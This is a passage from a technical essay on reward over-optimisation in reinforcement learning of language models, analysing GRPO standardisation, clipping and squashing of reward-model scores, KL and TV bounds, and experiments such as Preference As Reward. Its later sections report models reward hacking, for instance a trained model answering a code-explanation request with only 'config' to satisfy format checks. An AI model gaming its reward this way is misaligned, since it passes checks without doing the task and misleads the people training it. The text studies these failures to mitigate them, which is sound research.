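No weight can exceed √(G − 1), whatever the scores are. To prove this, let d be the amount by which one score exceeds the group mean. The deviations of all G scores add up to zero, so the other G − 1 deviations add up to −d. Their squares add up to at least d² / (G − 1), with equality when the G − 1 deviations are all equal. The sum of all G squares is therefore at least d² + d² / (G − 1) = d² × G / (G − 1). Dividing by G gives a variance of at least d² / (G − 1), so d is at most √(G − 1) standard deviations.

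The limit is 1 for a group of 2, about 2.65 for 8 and about 7.94 for 64. A response reaches it when all the others have the same lower score. (If the software divides by G − 1 instead of G when computing the variance, the limit is (G − 1)/√G, or 2.47 for a group of 8.) In a group of 2, the weights are always 1 and −1 unless the scores are equal, so only the sign of the difference matters, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out.

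The same argument applied to the reference policy shows that a response with probability p can be up to √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean. For a response with probability one in a billion, that limit is about 31,600 standard deviations. The limit for a group is small because each sample makes up 1/G of the group.

Normalising the scores adds some protection, because a single sample with a score of a million can't dominate an update. But it doesn't turn the reward model into a bounded reward function, because a reward function gives each response one value, and a normalised score depends on the other samples in the group. The table shows the weight of "good" in four different groups of eight, using raw scores.

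| The other seven responses | Weight of "good" |
|---|---|
| Seven "ordinary" | 2.65 |
| Six "ordinary", one "exploit" | −0.36 |
| Seven "good" | 0 |
| Seven "exploit" | −2.65 |

There is therefore no range to use in the range × TV bound. The weights in each group also average exactly 0 however far the policy has moved, so the average weight can't measure reward. Capping each step doesn't cap the total either, because "exploit" has the highest weight in every mixed group that contains it, so each of those updates favours it.

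### Rare successes and the dispute over the standard deviation

Group standardisation gives very different scores equal weight. The comparison below shows the weight of one high-scoring response among seven ordinary ones, with and without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

| Response | Score minus group mean | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.35 | 2.65 |
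| Exploit, bounded score of 1 | 0.44 | 2.65 |
| Exploit, raw score of 50 | 43.3 | 2.65 |

This helps with raw scores. "Exploit" no longer has an enormous lead over "good", and because "good" is 100 times more common under the reference policy, the early updates mostly favour it. When score differences are small, however, the division magnifies a rare success. If a verifier awards 1 to a single correct answer out of eight and 0 to the rest, the division triples that answer's weight, from 0.875 to 2.65. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates the same factor of nearly 3 for groups of 8, and up to 10 for groups of 64 to 128.

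*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* criticises dividing by the standard deviation as a difficulty bias. When the model nearly always gets a question right, or nearly always gets it wrong, the rewards have a small standard deviation, so the question receives more weight than the average accuracy justifies. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but omits the division. In the paper's experiments, Dr. GRPO kept responses shorter, especially incorrect ones. But it also removes a division by response length, and the experiments removed both divisions at once, so they don't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

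Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the size of the effect for right-or-wrong rewards. Subtracting the group mean leaves the objective unchanged, because it is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to comparing each response with the average of the others. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the objective, in large groups, from the success probability p to 2 arcsin √p. A small increase in p then counts 1/√(p(1 − p)) times as much, which is 2 at p = 0.5, 4.6 at p = 0.05 and 32 at p = 0.001. Using measured solve rates for 215,608 mathematical problems, they estimate that the division raises extremely easy or hard problems' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%.

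Leaving out groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, because they provide no signal, also biases the estimated advantage. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the division rescales this bias without removing it.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way to choose the step size. They prove that when a prompt's rewards vary little, the objective for that prompt has little curvature, so its gradient changes slowly as the parameters change. Larger steps are then safe, and the division produces them. In their tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, the division improved training accuracy by about 3 percentage points on easy questions and 7 on hard ones after 300 iterations. They found no clear difference with a 7-billion-parameter model that could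 already solve most of its training problems. In Bay and Yearick's own simulation, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled, which also favours the division.

The defence is convincing for verifiers, whose rare successes are usually correct answers. The theory assumes that each question has exactly one correct answer and that the reward identifies it, so it doesn't cover a reward model whose rare success is an exploit.

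With a KL penalty, dividing by the standard deviation can even undo the benefit of bounded scores. GRPO applies the penalty separately from the standardised weights, so dividing by a small standard deviation makes the penalty weaker relative to the weights. In this example, a prompt has only two possible responses, "ordinary" and "exploit", and "exploit" again has a reference probability of 0.001. The table shows the probability at which "exploit" settles if training uses groups of eight and follows the average update until that update reaches zero.

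| β | Mean only, bounded scores | Mean only, raw scores | Standardised, either scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 0.013 |

The last column is the same for bounded and raw scores because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the size of the difference between the two responses. At β = 1, standardising the raw scores prevents "exploit" from taking over. At β = 0.2, bounded scores alone hold "exploit" below 1%, but standardising them lets it take over almost completely. A developer who bounds the scores to make a penalty effective should therefore check that the training software doesn't standardise them afterwards.

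## What does clipping or squashing the scores change?

Rescaling can't make an extreme score less extreme relative to the others. In the three-response example, the gap between the raw scores of "exploit" and "ordinary" is about 124 times the gap between "good" and "ordinary", and this ratio stays the same whatever zero and unit the developer chooses.

*Clipping* replaces every score above a ceiling with the ceiling, and often every score below a floor with the floor. *Squashing* passes the scores through a smooth bounded function such as the sigmoid. Both shrink extreme scores the most. Clipping the raw scores at 1 lowers "exploit" from 50 to 1 and leaves the other two scores unchanged, which gives the example's bounded scores. The lead of "exploit" is then only 1.25 times that of "good".

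Clipping or squashing the scores doesn't change the ranking of the responses, except that clipping can create ties at the ceiling or floor. Apart from those ties, methods that use only the ranking are unaffected. For example, best-of-n sampling picks the same winner from squashed scores as from raw ones. Fu and colleagues make this point about online DPO, in which the policy generates two responses and then trains on which one the reward model scores higher.

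### Three kinds of limit, with raw and bounded scores

The table shows the best policy under a hard limit on TV, a TV penalty and a KL penalty.

| | "Exploit", h = 50 | True reward, h = 50 | "Exploit", h = 1 | True reward, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.001 | 0.5395 | 0.001 | 0.5395 |
| TV at most 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.5145 | 0.051 | 0.5145 |
| TV penalty, β = 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
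| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.023 | 0.824 |

Under the hard limit, bounding the scores changes neither the policy nor the true loss, because "exploit" ranks first whether its score is 1 or 50.

Under the TV penalty, "exploit" still leads "ordinary" by 0.5, which is more than β, so all the probability of "ordinary" moves to "exploit". Bounding the scores only lets "good" keep its probability, because "good" is just 0.1 below the top. A β above 0.5 would stop the move to "exploit", but it would also stop every other move, so no β makes the policy better than the reference policy.

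Bounding the scores helps a great deal only with the KL penalty. With bounded scores, "exploit" leads "good" by only 0.1, so at β = 0.1 its odds against "good" are multiplied by e^(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7, compared with e^491 for raw scores. Since "good" starts out 100 times more common than "exploit", it still ends up with most of the probability. The resulting policy has a TV of 0.76 from the reference policy, fifteen times what the hard limit allows, and is far better by true reward.

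Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding each response's score prevents catastrophic Goodhart under a KL penalty, but squashing the average score does not. Suppose a policy gives a response with a score of one million once in 10,000 samples. This adds 100 to the average, enough to push a sigmoid of the average almost to 1 while barely increasing the KL divergence. If the developer squashes each score to between 0 and 1 before averaging, the same response adds at most 0.0001. Kwa and colleagues argue that when scores are heavy-tailed, every near-optimal policy for the squashed average has about the same true reward as the reference policy.

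### Where the ceiling goes

At a ceiling of 0.9, "exploit" and "good" tie. Different limits resolve the tie in different ways.

With a hard TV limit of 0.05, moving probability to "good" or to "exploit" raises the clipped average equally. Expected true reward can therefore be anywhere from 0.5145, if all the moved probability goes to "exploit", to 0.5595, if it all goes to "good". A TV penalty doesn't break the tie either. At β = 0.3, all the probability of "ordinary" still moves, and the policies that tie for best have expected true rewards from 0.09 to 0.899.

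A KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of the more common response. Two responses with equal scores get the same density ratio, so "good" stays 100 times as likely as "exploit". At β = 0.1, "exploit" has a probability of 0.009 and the true reward is 0.836. Even as β approaches zero, the probability of "exploit" never exceeds 1/101, and the true reward approaches 0.891. With a ceiling of 1, the probability of "exploit" instead approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

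This also explains how a KL penalty works with *binary rewards*, which are 1 for responses that pass some test and 0 for the rest. A score becomes a binary reward when the ceiling and the floor meet at one threshold. As β falls, the best policy approaches the reference policy restricted to responses that pass, so exploits make up the same share of passing responses as they did before training. That share is 1/101 with a threshold of 0.8, but 1 with a threshold of 0.95, because then only "exploit" passes.

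Choosing the right ceiling therefore requires some knowledge of where the scores stop tracking quality. Fu and colleagues measured response quality separately and found that, in one of their training set-ups, several runs began to deteriorate when the average score reached about 6. Another reward model would have a different threshold.

### How bounded scores and a KL penalty limit total variation

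If the scores have a range R, a KL penalty produces a TV limit of its own. The best policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(r̂/β) and a common constant. The density ratios of any two responses therefore differ by at most a factor of

K = e^(R/β).

Let G again be the set of responses that gain probability, with total probability q under the reference policy and p under the new one. TV is then p − q. The odds of G can rise by at most a factor K:

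p / (1 − p) ≤ K × q / (1 − q).

For a given K, the difference p − q is largest when q = 1 / (1 + √K) and p = √K / (1 + √K). Subtracting gives

TV(π, π0) ≤ (√K − 1) / (√K + 1) = tanh(R / 4β),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that is close to x for small x and levels off at 1.

Cohen and Fausti (2023) prove in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* that TV is at most tanh(H/4) for any two distributions, where H is the difference between the largest and smallest values of their log density ratio. They also show that some pairs of distributions reach this limit. For the KL-penalised policy and its reference policy, H is at most R/β, so TV is at most tanh(R/(4β)). With R = 1 and β = 1, a binary reward reaches this limit if 38% of the reference policy's responses earn it. The KL-penalised policy then earns it 62% of the time, so TV is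 0.24.

The factor K also limits the density ratio of each response, so a rare exploit stays rare unless K is very large. The last column of the table applies to an exploit that makes up one in a million of the reference policy's responses.

| β, for R = 1 | Cap on TV | Cap on the density ratio | Highest probability of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 2.7 | 0.0000027 |
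| 0.1 | 0.99 | 22,000 | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 0.9999 | 490 million | 0.998 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 3 × 10^43 | 1.000 |

At β = 0.1, the cap on TV rules out almost nothing, but the cap on the density ratio still limits the exploit's probability to about 2%. The density ratio cap is therefore more useful for a rare exploit.

The tanh bound applies to the fully optimised policy, which a real training run may never reach. A weaker bound covers any policy that scores at least as well as the reference policy after the KL penalty is subtracted. For such a policy, β × KL is at most the proxy gain, and the proxy gain is at most R × √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. Solving for KL and applying Pinsker's inequality again gives TV ≤ R / (2β). When R = 1 and β = 1, this bound is 0.5, about twice the tanh bound.

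### The coefficients that developers use

β has to be about five times the range of the scores to guarantee a TV of at most 0.05. Coefficients in language-model training are usually much smaller, but papers apply them to different quantities, so comparing them requires care.

At every token, Fu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a coefficient times the logarithm of the token's density ratio. If later rewards are not discounted, these logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole response's density ratio, so the coefficient is the β of this section. Its default value is 0.005. For a reward between 0 and 1, R / 4β is then 50, and the tanh bound equals 1 to more than 40 decimal places. Limiting TV to 0.05 at this β would require a reward range of 0.001.

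In GRPO, the KL penalty is usually a separate term in the loss. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, use a coefficient of 0.001 and test values up to 0.05. If the software averages the penalty over tokens, the coefficient on the KL of the whole response is divided by the response's length, so 0.001 becomes 0.000002 for a response of 500 tokens. Dividing the rewards by a group's standard deviation weakens the penalty further. Even without the averaging and the division by the standard deviation, the cap on TV is 0.9999 at the largest coefficient they tried.

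The TV limit is therefore vacuous in practice, but the cap on the density ratio still restricts extremely unlikely text. At R = 1 and β = 0.005, the cap is e^200. The high-scoring token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found by direct search had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama, so the best policy would practically never produce it. With raw scores that range over 20 points, the cap would be e^4,000 and would exclude nothing. But the usual results of over-optimisation, such as long, repetitive or vague answers, are far more likely under the reference policy than a string of random tokens, and a cap of e^200 is loose enough for them to dominate the best policy's output.

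### Preference As Reward

The most direct test of bounded scores comes from Fu and colleagues, who propose a method called *Preference As Reward* (PAR). For each prompt, the reference policy writes one or more responses, and the reward model scores them. The training reward is

σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y_ref)),

averaged over the reference responses y_ref. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the reward model's own prediction of how often a labeller would prefer the new response to the reference one. It lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the reference score also removes the arbitrary zero point of each prompt. The default is ten reference responses per prompt, but one worked about as well.

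Their main experiments used PPO to fine-tune Gemma2-2B, a small open model, on the UltraFeedback-Binarized prompts. They tracked the average score and the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which the judge model DeepSeek-V3 chose the trained model's response over one from the model before reinforcement learning. The win rate stands in for true reward.

A first set of runs changed one thing at a time. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the score and raised the win rate. Clipping the scores at a fixed ceiling, such as 5.0, did the same, and a lower ceiling helped more. PAR scored about the same as the run with a coefficient of 0.1 but had a higher win rate. This comparison is useful because two policies with the same average score can differ greatly in how much of that score comes from exploitation.

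The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one pass through the training prompts, again with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The model before reinforcement learning scores 50% by definition, and its responses have an average length of 899.

| Training reward | Win rate adjusted for length (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.10 | 0.37 | 2,008 |
| Running standardisation | 0.03 | 0.12 | 3,183 |
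| Running clip | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.56 | 53.79 | 1,556 |
| Running min–max | 66.98 | 70.93 | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.81 | 75.37 | 1,207 |

The total failure of this clip isn't evidence against bounded rewards, because a ceiling protects only if the policy can't raise it, and here the policy could. The clip cut scores off at one standard deviation above and below their running mean, both of which changed with the policy. In the three-response example, the mean plus one standard deviation is about 2.2 under the reference policy. It rises to about 14 when "exploit" reaches 5% of responses and to about 50 when it reaches half of them, where the clip no longer removes anything.

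Running min–max scaling also depends on statistics that change, and its advantage did not last when training continued for a second pass. Its win rate declined, as did that of WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, while PAR's stayed high.

These results concern the end of training. Fu and colleagues also compared the best checkpoint of each run, and there the differences nearly disappear. Training on the raw score reached an adjusted win rate of 70.48% at its best checkpoint, very close to PAR's final 70.81%. The other methods peaked between about 69% and 72%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does not improve peak performance. A developer who can measure quality throughout training could train on raw scores, stop before quality falls, and lose little. PAR helps more when the developer can't tell when to stop, as is usual when true reward is hard to measure.

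The experiments also don't establish why bounding helped. It may have reduced the policy's incentive to seek extreme scores, or it may have made training numerically easier. PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the reward still to come, and very large rewards make the critic hard to fit. The paper reports a smaller and more stable critic loss with PAR. In two of its other set-ups, the average score in the run with raw scores first rose while the win rate fell, and then the score collapsed too. The first phase is over-optimisation. The second must be a failure of training, because exploiting the reward model would not lower the score. The collapsed runs in the table may combine over-optimisation with training failure.

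The paper's theoretical argument is only about stability. It bounds the variance of the total reward by 1 / (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. The bound is infinite at γ = 1.

### Why the shape of the curve matters

Bounding the reward was not enough by itself. Fu and colleagues tried a bounded function of the centred score that rises slowly at first and steeply later. Training with this function gave a lower win rate than PAR early on and showed signs of reward hacking later. Training on the centred score without squashing also did much worse than PAR.

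The function's slope explains most of this, because it determines how much an extra point of score adds to the reward being optimised. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 where a response ties with the reference response, 0.16 where the predicted preference is 80%, and less than 0.01 at a lead of 5 points. Early gains in score therefore raise the reward much more than gains at extreme scores, which add almost nothing. Fu and colleagues found that predicted preferences agreed fairly well with win rates up to about 0.8 and poorly beyond that, so a function that is steepest at the top would give the largest reward increases where the scores are least reliable.

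Centring matters for the same reason. If ordinary responses to a prompt score around 5, an uncentred sigmoid turns an improvement from 5 to 6 into a gain of 0.004, compared with 0.23 with centring. In the experiments, centred versions of the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and a fitted polynomial had similar win rates, and all beat their uncentred versions.

The log-sigmoid reward in the table is log σ(r̂ − c), where c is the 85th percentile of the scores of reference responses, estimated from their mean and variance. It is bounded above by 0 but has no lower bound. It flattens out at higher scores than PAR because its centre is about one standard deviation higher, which may be why it only partly prevented the decline.

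The three-response example shows another condition, on the width of the curve. The table gives the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 for different transformations of the raw scores. PAR uses "ordinary" as the reference response.

| Transformation | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Probability of "exploit" | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.9 | 50 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Ceiling of 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.023 | 0.824 |
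| Ceiling of 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.836 |
| PAR | 0.5 | 0.599 | 1.000 | 0.113 | 0.525 |
| Sigmoid ten times as steep | 0.5 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.011 | 0.863 |

PAR prevents the takeover, but true reward ends slightly below the reference policy's 0.5395. The sigmoid shrinks the 0.4-point lead of "good" over "ordinary" to 0.099, while "exploit" still leads "ordinary" by 0.5. Even the best β, about 0.17, raises true reward only to 0.557. Multiplying the scores by ten before applying the sigmoid puts "good" near the top of the curve, so "exploit" can score only slightly higher.

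Rescaling before squashing therefore matters, even though rescaling alone adds no protection. The scale should spread the differences in quality that developers care about across most of the steep part of the curve. Fu and colleagues found that sigmoids two and three times as steep performed about as well as the standard one, which suggests that their reward model's scores already had a suitable scale. They leave open how to choose the bounds or the steepness.

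### Results on other models and algorithms

The same group got more mixed results in further experiments. They trained models on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons with PPO, GRPO and A2C, a simpler relative of PPO that does not clip its updates.

PAR helped most where training on raw scores was unstable. With Llama3.1-8B and PPO, the raw-score run showed reward hacking and then collapsed, while the PAR run trained steadily. With Gemma2-2B and A2C, the win rate ended at 0.40 with raw scores and at about 0.74 with PAR. With Qwen3-4B-Base, PAR made little difference under PPO and did slightly worse than raw scores under GRPO, with a final win rate of 0.81 compared with 0.84.

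The run with Llama3.1-8B and GRPO is the clearest case of over-optimisation with a bounded reward. With raw scores, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 while the score kept rising. With PAR, the win rate also fell, to about 0.62, but the decline was less than half as large. Plain DPO, which uses no reward model during training and searches less aggressively for high scores, did better than both, reaching about 0.74.

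A weaker effect under GRPO is unsurprising, because GRPO already limits the influence of a single extreme score. Bounding can still change the weights within a group, which linear rescaling cannot do. In a group of six "ordinary" responses, one "good" and one "exploit", standardising the raw scores gives "good" a weight of −0.36, so the update discourages it. After clipping at 0.9, "good" and "exploit" both have a weight of 1.73, but "exploit" appears in far fewer groups at the start.

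### What a ceiling and a floor hide

A ceiling removes the difference between a good response and a better one. Suppose the reward model has no flaw, and the response with reference probability 0.001 is now an excellent answer instead of an exploit, with a true reward and a score of 2. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the best policy gives this answer 99.8% of the time and has an expected true reward of almost 2. With a ceiling of 0.9, it gives the answer less than 1% of the time, and its expected true reward is 0.853. The calculation is the same one that held "exploit" below 1%, because the ceiling lowers a high score whether or not the score is accurate.

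Clipping or squashing the scores loses more information as training succeeds. Once most responses score well above the reference response, the sigmoid gives them all nearly the same reward, with a lead of 3 points earning 0.953 and a lead of 5 points earning 0.993. When all the responses in a GRPO group reach a hard ceiling, the group provides no signal. A developer can restore the distinctions by comparing new responses with a stronger reference response, but each such update raises the raw score at which the reward levels off.

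A floor causes a different problem, because it hides how bad the worst responses are. Suppose a model can answer a type of question cautiously, for a score of 0.5, or confidently, which scores 0.9 in 95% of cases and −20 in the other 5%, where the answer is dangerously wrong. If the model can't tell these cases apart in advance, the confident style averages 0.855 − 1 = −0.145, and training favours caution. With a floor at 0, the confident style averages 0.855, and training favours it instead. The monitoring software would also report a higher average score.

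Under a KL penalty, a ceiling on the scores is enough to limit a rare exploit, even without a floor. No density ratio can exceed e^((ceiling − μ)/β), where μ is the average clipped score under the reference policy, because the average of e^(r̂/β) is at least e^(μ/β) by Jensen's inequality. The log-sigmoid also has a ceiling but no floor, so a response that scores 20 below its reference point still gets a reward of about −20. PAR gives nearly the same reward to a response that scores 5 below as to one that scores 20 below (0.007 and almost exactly 0). A developer who worries about rare disasters therefore has a reason to clip only the top, provided the critic can handle very negative rewards.

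### Bounded rewards that models still exploit

Yoon and colleagues study a reward that is bounded from the start. Each training prompt contains a request and between one and five constraints on the form of the answer, such as a word limit or a required symbol. Programs check whether the response meets the constraints, but not whether it answers the request. The reward is the fraction of constraints met, so it lies between 0 and 1.

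After training on this reward with GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B met the constraints on 41.44% of prompts in IFBench, a benchmark of the same type, up from 22.22%. The average quality of its responses, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 3.98 to 2.16. Across five model configurations, constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93% and quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

Some responses show how this happens. Asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, the trained model wrote only "config". Asked to define four musical forms in a list with a special marker before each item, it listed the names without defining them. Both responses met their constraints. The average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

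No ceiling on the reward could have prevented this, because the exploit earns the same 1 as a full answer that meets the constraints. A strong enough KL penalty would preserve the reference policy's proportions among passing responses, most of which are more informative than a single word, but the penalty in this experiment was far too weak. On prompts where a model passed both before and after training, quality fell by 1.26 points on average across the five configurations, although the reward for those responses hardly changed. A very short answer has few opportunities to break a constraint, so it was probably the easiest way for the network to pass reliably.

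One of the stronger penalties tested, with a coefficient of 0.05, brought Qwen3-1.7B's quality back to 3.98. It did this by preventing nearly all the learning, so constraint satisfaction was only 23.00%, barely above the model's starting point.

They also tried to repair the reward by adding a second bounded term, a bonus of at most 0.1. The bonus rose with the average probability per token that the reference policy would give the response if it saw only the request, and was meant to favour text that reads like a natural answer. Instead, the model learned to write predictable, repetitive text. Its responses grew to 1,677 tokens and quality fell to 1.91, lower than with no bonus. Judging by the average log-likelihoods, this change added only about 0.03 to the reward. GRPO probably magnified the effect, because when every response in a group meets the same constraints, their rewards differ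 only in the bonus, and dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges that difference.

Their final method, CALIF, allows a higher score to receive a lower reward. It gives a fixed bonus of 0.1 for likelihoods within a certain range and sets the whole reward to zero above that range. The upper limit is the likelihood of the reference policy's own answer to the request without constraints, and the lower limit is the likelihood of its answer with them. On Qwen3-1.7B, constraint satisfaction rose to 28.78% and quality stayed at 4.01. Without the upper limit, quality fell to 3.51, and without the lower one it fell to 2.16. Clipping at the upper limit would have left overly predictable text with the full bonus. Setting the reward to zero above that limit instead changes the ranking by placing such text below an ordinary answer.
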